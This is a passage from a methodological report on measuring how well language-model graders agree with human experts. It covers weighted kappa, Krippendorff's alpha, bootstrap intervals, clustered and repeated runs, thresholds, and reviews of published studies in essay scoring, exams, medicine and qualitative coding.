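Much smaller minimums appear in the literature. Cicchetti and Fleiss (1977), in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, simulated pairs of raters whose grades were unrelated, on scales with three to seven categories. They generated between 1,000 and 8,000 tables for each condition and checked whether kappa divided by its standard error followed a normal distribution, as the usual test requires. The fit was acceptable once the number of cases reached about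 twice the square of the number of categories, or roughly 20 cases for three categories and 100 for seven. Researchers had previously thought 200 cases were necessary. The result held even when one rater gave mostly low grades and the other mostly high ones.

By this rule, a four-point scale needs 32 answers. But the simulation covered only the test of whether agreement is better than chance. With 32 answers, the interval around a linear kappa of 0.65 would be about ±0.18, which is too wide for most decisions about a model. It is better to base the number of answers on the precision or statistical power the study needs, as Cantor does when planning studies with kappa.

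### Resampling the answers

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. The researcher draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some answers appear several times and others not at all. Kappa for this new sample will differ a little from the original. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappas gives the 95% confidence interval. For finite samples, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer this method to the formulas.

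The skewed table's kappa depends too heavily on the one answer that both raters graded 2. That answer is missing from 37% of the bootstrap resamples, and kappa is 0 or lower in all of those.

Hughes uses a slightly different version for alpha, which resamples the items and recalculates the observed disagreement each time but keeps the expected disagreement from the full data. In the first ten conversations of Fang and colleagues' example, the seven misses by one point give an observed disagreement of 0.7, and the expected disagreement is 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. The middle 95% of resamples contain four to ten misses, so the interval for alpha is −0.11 to 0.56. For Krippendorff's example with twelve units and four observers, Hughes reports an interval of 0.46 to 1.00 around the alpha of 0.743.

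Krippendorff's own bootstrap is less reliable because it draws pairs of grades as if they were independent, although pairs from the same item are related. In Hughes's simulations, its 95% intervals were far too narrow and contained the true value only 74% of the time. The R packages kripp.boot and icr use this method, and Evalica's bootstrap is of the same kind, according to its documentation.

### Answers that belong together

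All the methods so far treat the answers as independent. But several answers often respond to the same prompt, and a model that misunderstands the prompt may misgrade all of them. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that one mistake can also affect several criteria for the same answer.

Suppose the 100 answers came from 20 prompts with five answers each, and the values of *v* correlated at 0.3 among answers to the same prompt. The variance of kappa would then be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.052 to 0.077 and the interval would widen from ±0.10 to ±0.15, so the 100 answers would give about the same precision as 45 independent ones.

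The remedy is to resample whole groups, which here means drawing 20 prompts with replacement and including all five answers to each. If every answer has grades on several criteria and the result combines them, all of an answer's grades should stay together. With only a handful of prompts, even this method estimates the uncertainty poorly, and the study needs more prompts rather than more answers per prompt.

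Resampling also helps compare two models that graded the same answers. Their kappas tend to rise and fall together because both are measured against the same expert on the same hard answers. *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients* addresses this case, where an older test by Fleiss doesn't work because it requires independent samples. In each resample, the researcher calculates both kappas and subtracts one from the other. If the interval for the difference excludes 0, one model agrees with the expert better, even if the two separate intervals overlap. The same method works for the difference between a model's agreement and the human baseline.

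### When the model disagrees with itself

A language model normally picks its words partly at random (sampling), so it may grade the same answer differently the next time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this variation in *Rating Roulette* by running three models three times each with identical prompts and settings. The models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles on the SummaC benchmark and compared pairs of conversations on MT-Bench.

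| Model | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy: one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries.)

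Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. When the models graded summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had good agreement between runs on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had poor agreement on fluency.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off makes a model's grades worse, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and no model's drop was larger than the standard deviation between its ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote has a clearer benefit, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

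All three models have open weights and are now old, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, even the smaller Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, so the setup seems to matter a lot. Researchers should measure the variation for their own model and prompt, for example with alpha across three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier would like the same information about people, since existing benchmarks don't record whether human raters repeat their own grades.

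Fang and colleagues suggest running the model several times and averaging the coefficients to include this variation in the result. That average applies if the model will grade each answer once in practice. If it will instead grade each answer three times and report the median, kappa should be calculated from the medians, and it will usually be higher.

If a model grades the same 100 answers three times, the bootstrap should keep all the runs for each answer together. Treating the runs as 300 separate answers would cut the standard error from 0.052 to 0.030, although the study still has only 100 answers and one expert grade for each.

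The interval from a single run already includes random variation in the model's grades, as long as the variation affects each answer separately. Adding the spread between runs would count that variation twice. The interval doesn't cover changes that affect all the grades at once, such as a provider replacing the model without changing its name.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch end with a checklist of eleven items, some of which concern only yes/no verdicts or panels of models. For one model and one expert on an ordinal scale, the others come down to this:

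- Name the scale and list all its categories, including "cannot assess" if the raters could choose it.
- Name the coefficient and its weights or difference function, and give exact agreement next to it.
- Print the full agreement table.
- Explain how you treated refusals, "cannot assess" and unreadable outputs, and give the rate of each and the coverage.
- Report each criterion separately. If you also give a combined figure, explain how you combined them.
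- If a rater gave every answer the same grade on some criterion, print the counts and mark any undefined coefficient as not available.

Their checklist doesn't include intervals, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper, or the details that someone would need to repeat the grading. Two more items cover these:

- Give the 95% interval, the number of answers and prompts, and the unit you resampled.
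- Give the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the date, the number of runs, and the software that calculated the coefficient.

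## How closely do language models agree with experts in published studies?

Published results range from no agreement to agreement close to that between experts. Much of this variation comes from differences in the task, the grading instructions and how each study calculates agreement, so an overall average would mean little.

### Essay scoring

The largest collection of results on ordinal scales comes from essay scoring. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They recorded quadratic kappa for 38 and a correlation for another 22. The quadratic kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, a common target for automated essay scoring.

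Li and colleagues did not average the studies' results because some studies reported only their best result, while others gave an average or a range over many prompts. In one study, quadratic kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. If its researchers had published only the best result, the synthesis would have recorded 0.59.

The synthesis doesn't report how well the human raters in each study agreed with one another. A kappa of 0.50 could therefore come from a poor model or from essays that people also grade inconsistently. Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and sample essays, and when the essays came from standard public datasets instead of classrooms. Some of the public essays may have been in the models' training data, which would make those results a poor guide to new essays.

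### One model, two examinations

Two studies from 2026 used quadratic kappa to compare models with teachers, and both included Gemini 3 Pro. Its kappa was 0.89 in one and 0.27 in the other.

The higher figure comes from *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026). Three instructors independently graded 1,200 short answers in which computer engineering students wrote Linux commands. Each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, and the models graded in steps of 0.05. The study compared four models' grades to the instructors' consensus, with and without the instructors' rubric in the prompt.

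| Grader | Quadratic kappa, no rubric | Quadratic kappa, with rubric | Average error in points, no rubric | Average error in points, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.767 | 0.845 | 0.184 | 0.132 |
| GLM 5 | 0.773 | 0.838 | 0.170 | 0.126 |
| Pairs of instructors | – | 0.948 | – | 0.028 |

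The rubric raised kappa by 0.06 to 0.08 for every model, more than the difference of about 0.05 between the best and worst models. No model reached the instructors' level of agreement. The gap between the models and the instructors is slightly larger than it looks because the models were compared with a consensus, which gave them an advantage. A fourth instructor as reliable as the other three would reach about 0.965 with that consensus.

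These kappas are high partly because most of the answers were either completely right or completely wrong. On average, an instructor gave full marks to 557 of the 1,200 answers and no marks to 350. If the grades were shuffled, a zero would often be paired with full marks, so the disagreement expected by chance is large, especially with quadratic weights. Agreement was lower on questions about more complex commands.

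In *Human-in-the-Loop Benchmarking of Heterogeneous LLMs for Automated Competency Assessment* (Bhusal, Mahatha and colleagues, 2026), two teachers and four models assessed the mathematics work of 33 Grade 10 students in Nepal. They placed the students on a four-level scale (awareness, application, mastery, influence) for competencies such as comprehension and operational fluency. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two teachers was 0.865.

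| Model | Quadratic kappa with teacher 1 | Quadratic kappa with teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The difference between the two tasks probably explains most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.27. The Linux rubric lists acceptable solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each. In the mathematics study, a grader has to infer from a student's working whether it shows "mastery" or "influence". The teachers had helped design the rubric, so they knew what those words were meant to mean. The models also worked from machine transcriptions of the students' handwriting, which may have introduced errors.

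Bhusal and colleagues conclude that following instructions matters more than a model's size in this kind of task, but four models and one prompt are not enough to establish that. The study does show that two teachers can agree closely when grading with a rubric that doesn't give a model enough information to grade as they do.

### Workplace skills and scientific laws

The experts agreed with each other much less in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*. Two raters read conversations in which a person worked on a group task with simulated teammates. They graded the person's conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or marked a skill "NA" if there was too little evidence. The kappas between the experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. This range includes unweighted kappas for whether to give a grade and quadratic kappas for which grade to give.

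The grades that showed similar agreement with the experts came from the model and a regression together. The model graded each of the person's turns 20 times, and the regression, which was fitted to the experts' ratings, turned the results into a grade for the conversation. The regression can correct for a model that is consistently too lenient or too strict. The researchers tested it on conversations left out of the fitting, so the result is a fair estimate for the whole system, but the model alone might have agreed with the experts less.

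The same team also had a model grade creative tasks completed by 180 students, scoring each item from 0 to 2. Kappa between the model and trained experts was 0.66 for single items, and the Pearson correlation for the students' total scores was 0.88. Totals are easier to get right because errors on different items partly cancel out. Correlation also ignores any difference in strictness between the model and the experts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much adding up the items improved agreement.

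In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a model judged how much of a hidden equation other models had recovered, on a five-level scale from unrelated to complete. On 135 answers, its quadratic weighted kappa with the majority grade of five experts was 0.84 (95% bootstrap interval ±0.05), within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The model's grade was within one level of the experts' grade on 98.5% of the answers.

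The model was probably a little worse than a typical expert. Its kappa with the consensus of the five experts was 0.84, the same as the average kappa between pairs of experts, but an expert who agreed that well with the others would reach about 0.90 with the consensus. The researchers chose the 135 answers to cover the model's grades about evenly, which is a sensible way to test every level, but kappa could be lower on a sample where most answers deserve the same grade.

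A rough estimate of linear kappa from the published details is about 0.71, assuming the grades were spread about evenly over the four levels that the model regularly used. The hundred-answer table has a slightly lower linear kappa of 0.65 and a quadratic kappa of 0.78.

### Medicine

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies in which a model graded clinical or health-related text. They summarized the results of those that reported one of three common measures:

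| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items with agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.68 |

The mean correlation is lower than the mean kappa, which would be unusual within a single study. But each row summarizes different studies, and several with low correlations dealt with counseling, where grading is more subjective. The table therefore can't show how the three measures relate to one another.

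The mean kappa of 0.76 has a similar problem, because it combines tasks as different as checking the quality of medical images (0.88) and sorting texts into four classes of clinical risk (0.67), and the review does not separate weighted from unweighted kappas. The risk classes are the closest thing here to a severity scale, so it would be useful to know how their kappa was weighted, if at all. A quadratic kappa of 0.67 would be clearly below the 0.78 in the hundred-answer table, but a linear one would be slightly above the table's linear kappa of 0.65.

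One study reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, which Li and colleagues present as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. But if the kappa is unweighted, the two figures imply a chance agreement of (0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.51, about what two equally common labels would produce. With only two labels, ordinary chance correction would explain the gap even without skewed ratings.

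Two other cases in the review show that a high agreement figure can depend on the measure or the material. One model agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is much easier to satisfy, because each expert added to the panel gives the model another chance to match. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered them. A model that agrees with experts on ordinary material may therefore agree less on unusual or misleading material.

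### Replies to users showing psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots' replies to messages from simulated users with delusions or hallucinations. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop seven criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Each criterion is a yes/no question rather than an ordinal scale, so linear, quadratic and unweighted kappa all have the same value.

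Two human raters applied the criteria to 64 replies, making 448 judgments each. Their kappa was 0.80, and they reached a consensus on their disagreements through discussion. Kappa with this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen 32B and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Gemini's kappa is close to the human baseline, but the study can't show that the two are equal. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, the 95% interval around 0.75 would be about ±0.06 for 448 independent judgments. These judgments are not independent, because the 64 replies respond to only 16 messages. Pooling the seven criteria may also have raised all of these kappas, since raters can get credit for knowing that the answer is usually yes for one question and usually no for another.

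Reese and colleagues chose yes/no questions partly because an earlier study of mental health conversations had found very little agreement between models and people on a ten-point scale. They suspect the long scale contributed to the low agreement, but the earlier study's criteria were also broader.

### Does the length of the scale matter?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the grading scale affects agreement between people and models. Twelve graduate students and six models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks of tasks such as rating summaries, detecting toxic text and judging how similar two sentences are. The students were not experts in these tasks. The main measure was an intraclass correlation between the students' mean grade and the models' mean grade, in a version that counts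 differences in strictness as disagreement.

| Scale | Students and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the male students' grades | Reliability of the female students' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.836 | 0.932 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the scale as an important part of a grader's design. The evidence for 0–5 in particular is weak, because its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, which is very small for 150 items. Agreement was lowest on 0–10, so the results don't show that agreement falls as scales get longer. The male students were also noticeably less consistent with one another on the 0–10 scale, so a few people may be responsible for much of the drop.

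The best scale also varied between benchmarks. The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement on four of the six, and the 0–10 and 0–100 scales on one each. Agreement varied much more by task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.52 for answers to open-ended questions to 0.91 for sentence similarity.

Students and models in the experiment could give fractional grades, such as 3.5 out of 5, so it doesn't test how many categories a scale should have, for example whether four whole-number grades work better than ten. That would need a separate test, and quadratic kappa would be a poor measure for it because it tends to rise with the number of categories.

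The experiment's results are also a reason not to convert grades from one scale to another. When the same model graded the same items on all three scales, its grades for toxic text were very consistent, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95, but the average for answers to open-ended questions was only 0.74. A model tested on a 0–10 scale should therefore be tested again before it grades on a 1–4 scale.

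### Measuring error in points

Some researchers report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's grade and the expert's. They often divide this error by the width of the scale to compare results across scales of different widths. In the hundred-answer table, the mean absolute error is 0.40 categories and the scale is three categories wide, so the normalized error is 13%.

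*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, uses this measure to compare five ways of setting up a model grader. It tests them on four expert-graded benchmarks, which cover student essays, two kinds of biology task and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. The simplest method, a single rubric, did best, lowering the normalized error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. On a scale from 1 to 4, that would be an improvement of 0.27 to 0.75 categories per answer. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria or optimizing the prompt automatically, generally did worse.

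Dev and colleagues also found that the best single-rubric grader was about as accurate as non-expert human graders, or more accurate, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They call the comparison with humans a small, preliminary pilot. It doesn't show that the model can replace an expert, because the model and the non-experts were both judged against experts' grades.

Average error in points is easy to understand and can show differences that look small in kappa. In the Linux study, the best model's quadratic kappa was 0.886, compared with 0.948 for pairs of instructors. Its average error was 0.100 points, more than three times the instructors' 0.028. The exam had 16 questions and was graded from 0 to 10, so a typical question was worth about 0.63 points and the model's error was about a sixth of that.

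The measure's main weakness is that it doesn't correct for chance. In the skewed table with 93 matches, the model has a normalized error of 2.3%, but a program that gives every answer a 1 has an error of only 1.3%. The grading-scale experiment provides a real example of a misleadingly low error. On the 0–5 scale, the open-ended questions had the lowest error of the six benchmarks (8.5%) but also the lowest intraclass correlation (0.52). When nearly all the answers deserve similar grades, a model can stay close to the human grades without distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

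Linear kappa avoids this weakness because it compares the mean absolute error with the error expected if the ratings were shuffled. A researcher who reports linear kappa has already calculated the mean absolute error in points and can easily report both.

### Which figures can be compared?

The next table lists what each figure measures. "Consensus" means a majority grade or one that the raters settled together.

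| Task | Source | Scale | Coefficient | Model compared with | Model's agreement | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Li and colleagues | Varies | Quadratic kappa | Varies | 0.00 to 0.97 | Not listed |
| Linux commands | Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Points, in steps of 0.05 | Quadratic kappa | Consensus of three | 0.84 to 0.89 with rubric | 0.95 |
| School mathematics | Bhusal and colleagues | Four levels | Quadratic kappa | Each teacher | −0.03 to 0.39 | 0.87 |
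| Collaboration | *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | 1 to 4, or NA | Quadratic kappa for grades, unweighted for NA | Individual experts | Similar to experts | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Scientific laws | *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Five levels | Quadratic kappa | Consensus of five | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Clinical risk | Li and colleagues | Four classes | Kappa, weights not given | Experts | 0.67 | Not listed |
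| Replies to users showing psychosis | Reese and colleagues | Yes/no | Unweighted kappa | Consensus of two | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |

Comparisons between models or prompts are safest within the same study, because the answers, raters and coefficient stay the same. Readers can also compare a model's figure with the agreement between experts in the same row, after allowing for the advantage a model gets from being compared with a consensus rather than a single expert.

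Comparisons between rows are much less reliable, even when both rows use quadratic kappa. The Linux grades were mostly at the two ends of the scale, which makes a high kappa easier to reach than if the answers had been similar in quality. The collaboration and mathematics studies both used four-level scales, but a kappa of 0.55 would match the agreement between experts in the collaboration study and be far below it in the mathematics study.

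The studies that name their weights for an ordinal scale all use quadratic weights, so a researcher should not compare a linear kappa with their results. The clinical risk result is too little evidence to establish what linear kappa a good model should reach on scales of harm or severity. A team that needs such a figure will have to measure agreement among its own experts.

### Do newer models agree more?

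The evidence is mixed on whether newer models agree more with experts. In the essay studies, GPT-4 usually agreed with people more than the older GPT-3.5 did, but Li and colleagues observed this pattern without testing it systematically. In the Nepalese study, Gemini 3 Pro agreed less with both teachers than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The difference was about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance with only 33 students.

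In the grading-scale experiment, GPT-4o from 2024 had the highest agreement with the students on the 0–5 scale, at 0.82. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.78 and 0.70, although the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have put the newer ones at a disadvantage. Mistral 7B, a small and older model, had the lowest agreement, at 0.60.

The language models in these studies are all now at least one generation behind the leading models, so their agreement figures probably understate what newer models can achieve on tasks where the older ones made plain mistakes. The improvement may be smaller where experts disagree among themselves or use criteria missing from the rubric, because a more capable model still can't predict one expert's random errors or apply an unwritten standard.

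## What value is high enough to rely on a model's grades?

No single value of kappa or alpha is high enough for every purpose. Two sets of thresholds are widely used, and both come from work with human raters. A team that adopts either set still has to consider how it will use the grades and which errors it can tolerate.

### Where the common thresholds come from

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) named six ranges of kappa: poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for one worked example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence that a "substantial" kappa is enough for any particular use.

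In Landis and Koch's own example, the label depends heavily on the weights. For 149 patients from Winnipeg, unweighted kappa was 0.21, which they label "fair". When they counted neighboring classes as agreement, kappa rose to 0.60, the top of the "moderate" range. For 69 patients from New Orleans, the same change raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.79, or from "fair" to "substantial".

Other writers have adapted the labels. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists them beside Altman's slightly different 1991 set and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings.

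Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from the manual for ATLAS.ti, a program for coding interviews and documents, summarizes his 2019 textbook's advice to aim for 1.000, accept data in most cases from 0.800, and reject anything below 0.667. Researchers usually treat values between 0.667 and 0.800 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

The reasoning behind these rules is more useful than the numbers. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant whether agreement is better than chance. They ask whether the remaining errors are tolerable in the analysis that follows. In their newspaper example, ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80, but only a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. The same data would therefore be a serious problem for one project and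 acceptable for another. (Their bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, so the real probabilities are less extreme.)

The thresholds are also meant for studies that test replicability, meaning that other coders would produce the same data. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes this from accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Comparing a model with an expert is closer to a test of accuracy, so a threshold for replicability is at best a rough guide.

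### One table, several verdicts

The thresholds don't carry over from one coefficient to another. The hundred-answer table gets a different verdict depending on which coefficient a researcher calculates:

| Coefficient | Value | Verdict by the usual thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | Moderate |
| Linear kappa | 0.65 | Substantial |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.78 | Substantial, close to almost perfect |
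| Nominal alpha | 0.50 | Reject |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.78 | Good enough for tentative conclusions |

By linear AC2, even the program that gives every answer a 2 would count as moderate, at 0.52.

Warrens explains why one set of labels for interpreting values cannot suit every weighted kappa, though researchers commonly apply the same guidelines to all of them. On three-category scales, the different versions seem to measure the same thing to different extents, and some usually give much higher values than others.

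No fixed rule converts a threshold for linear kappa into one for quadratic kappa, because quadratic kappa is 0.13 higher than linear kappa in the hundred-answer table but 0.02 lower in Cohen's table of psychiatric diagnoses. A threshold needs to be stated with its coefficient and weights, and even then it suits some distributions of grades better than others.

### Forty-six models in three tiers

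Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, sorted models by Krippendorff's thresholds. The models had to identify the main need in each of 150 invented interviews with refugees, using nine categories such as food, physical safety and discrimination. Two experienced coders did the same task independently, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. The study tested 46 configurations of 20 models, running each seven times per interview and taking its most common answer.

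Alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.92. Thirty-two configurations reached 0.80 and counted as reliable, six were tentative, and eight were unreliable. These are nominal alphas because the categories have no order. The hundred-answer table would also be unreliable if measured by nominal alpha.

Marston and colleagues report that the 95% intervals of the reliable models overlapped substantially, and they used further tests to tell those models apart. The uncertainty also affects which tier a model falls in. The results table doesn't list the intervals, but they can be estimated. The two coders disagreed on 5.3% of the interviews and had an alpha of 0.938, which implies an expected disagreement of about 0.86. Each additional mismatch in 150 interviews therefore lowers alpha by about 0.008. One more mismatch would have moved the lowest reliable model, at 0.807, into the tentative tier.

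Its interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.88. By the same estimate, only about half of the 32 reliable configurations have intervals entirely above 0.80. The tentative tier is 0.133 wide, but an interval in that region is at least 0.14 wide, so 150 interviews are too few to establish that any model belongs in that tier.

The tiers are still useful when intervals overlap. The data clearly separate a model at 0.90 from one at 0.60, but not the model at 0.672, which is tentative, from the one at 0.664, which is unreliable.

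Unusable answers also affected the tiers. GPT-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting matched the human codes in 79.9% of its runs and had an alpha of 0.845. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking matched them in 79.6% but had an alpha of 0.775. The alphas probably differ because alpha leaves out missing values, and 6.4% of GPT-oss-20b's outputs were invalid, compared with 0.7% of Claude's. A team that needs a code for every interview would find the two about equally good.

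### Four checks that say more than a label

A team can learn more from the human baseline, the lower end of the interval, agreement at the cutoff it will use to make a decision, and how much harm errors in each direction would do.

Agreement between human coders shows what is achievable on the same items. In the humanitarian study, the two coders disagreed with each other on eight interviews. The best model differed from the final codes on about ten and the lowest reliable model on about 25, even though comparison with a consensus favors the models. Marston and colleagues conclude that several models are comparable to experienced coders, which fits the best few of the 32 models but not all of them.

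They also argue that their coders set an unusually high standard, because aid organizations often leave this work to busy staff without special training. The baseline should come from the people who would otherwise do the grading. But the study didn't measure how well such staff agree, so it can't show that the models would do better.

Comparing the lower end of the interval with the minimum kappa a team needs helps protect against relying on a lucky sample. For the hundred-answer table, linear kappa is 0.65 with an interval of 0.55 to 0.75. If a team needs at least 0.60, this result doesn't show that the model meets the requirement. With the same pattern of grades, the team would need about 420 answers to raise the lower end to 0.60.

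Agreement at the cutoff matters because a coefficient for the whole scale can hide weak agreement there, as it did for the two pathologists. Warrens gives another example, in which two sets of ratings sort 232 people into three categories: no atopy (a tendency to allergic disease), atopy without neurodermatitis, and neurodermatitis. Linear kappa is 0.74, but kappa for neurodermatitis versus the other two categories is only 0.50, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.75. One set puts 12 people in the neurodermatitis category and the other puts 11, but only six people are in both.

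Finally, kappa doesn't reflect which errors do the most harm. Suppose a company wants to publish only the answers that the expert would grade 3 or 4. In the hundred-answer table, publishing the answers the model graded 3 or 4 would let through nine that the expert graded lower and hold back six that the expert would have passed. If letting a bad answer through is four times as harmful as holding back a good one, the total harm is 9 × 4 + 6 = 42. Publishing nothing would bring the total to only 40, because it would hold back the 40 good answers.

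The model can still be useful to this company with a stricter cutoff. If the company publishes only the answers the model grades 4, it holds back 25 good answers and publishes no bad ones, for a cost of 25. With only 15 published answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. But the example shows that a team can sometimes gain more by moving the cutoff than by finding a grader with a higher kappa.

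### A good kappa that hides missed severe answers

These checks matter most when the important grade is rare. Suppose an expert and a model grade 500 answers to medical questions for potential harm, from 1 (none) to 4 (severe):

| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: 1** | 170 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| **Expert: 2** | 25 | 130 | 25 | 0 | 180 |
| **Expert: 3** | 2 | 20 | 75 | 3 | 100 |
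| **Expert: 4** | 0 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 197 | 182 | 113 | 8 | 500 |

Exact agreement is 0.76 and quadratic kappa is 0.80. Linear kappa is 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.76, which lies entirely in the substantial range. But the model correctly grades only five of the 20 severe answers.

The yes/no kappas reveal the problem:

| Yes/no question | Observed disagreements | Expected disagreements | Kappa |
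|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grade above 1? | 57 | 239.4 | 0.76 |
| Is the grade above 2? | 53 | 182.9 | 0.71 |
| Is the grade above 3? | 18 | 27.4 | 0.34 |

The question about severe answers gets only 6% of the weight in linear kappa because it has so few expected disagreements. If the model never gave a 4 and graded those eight answers 3 instead, linear kappa would fall only to 0.71. If it identified all 20 severe answers, linear kappa would rise only to 0.77. With 500 answers, these overall kappas are too close to tell the models apart reliably.

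The team should therefore report directly that the model found five of 20 severe answers, or 25%. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 9% to 49%, and even 49% would be too low for many uses. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 70 severe answers. At the rate in this table, the team would have to grade about 1,800 answers to find that many, unless it deliberately added severe ones.

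### What a high value cannot show

If the model passes all four checks, it agrees well with the experts on those answers, but several other things could still be wrong.

When experts share a mistaken belief or misread the instructions in the same way, a model that copies their error gets a higher kappa than one that avoids it. Krippendorff warns that agreement among raters becomes deceptively high when they discuss how to read the instructions, settle doubts by consensus or receive undocumented training. Checking the experts' grades against something outside the panel, such as whether the advice in an answer works, gives evidence of the grades' accuracy that agreement alone can't provide.

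The model may also reach the right grades for the wrong reasons. In the humanitarian study, models sometimes coded an interview as being about education because it mentioned children, even when the story was not about learning. That shortcut would produce correct codes in any sample where people mostly mention children when talking about school. Researchers can test for such shortcuts by editing texts so that the shortcut and the correct criterion would give different grades.

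An overall coefficient can also hide differences between groups or topics. Four configurations in the humanitarian study had the same alpha, 0.899, but on the 19 interviews in which discrimination was the main need, two were strong, one was moderate and one was weak. The weak one tended to record the service the person had been denied, such as medical care, instead of the discrimination. With so few interviews, the difference between strong and weak could be as small as two or three interviews, but an aid organization would want to know about it before choosing a model.

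The same problem can reverse a comparison between AI systems. The answers in the hundred-answer table could have come from two systems, 50 from each. The model graded 22 answers too high and 15 too low. If all 22 came from system A and all 15 from system B, the model's average grade would be 0.48 too high for A and 0.32 too low for B. Even if the expert's average grades for the two systems were equal, the model would put A ahead by 0.80 of a grade, and linear kappa for the full table would still be 0.65.

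A high value also does not guarantee that agreement will hold on new material. Marston and colleagues used English interviews that Claude Opus 4.6 had written from their outlines, and they caution that real interviews contain dialect, translation errors and stronger emotion. They add that agreement under a carefully engineered prompt may not carry over to everyday use, where codebooks and prompts are often less polished.

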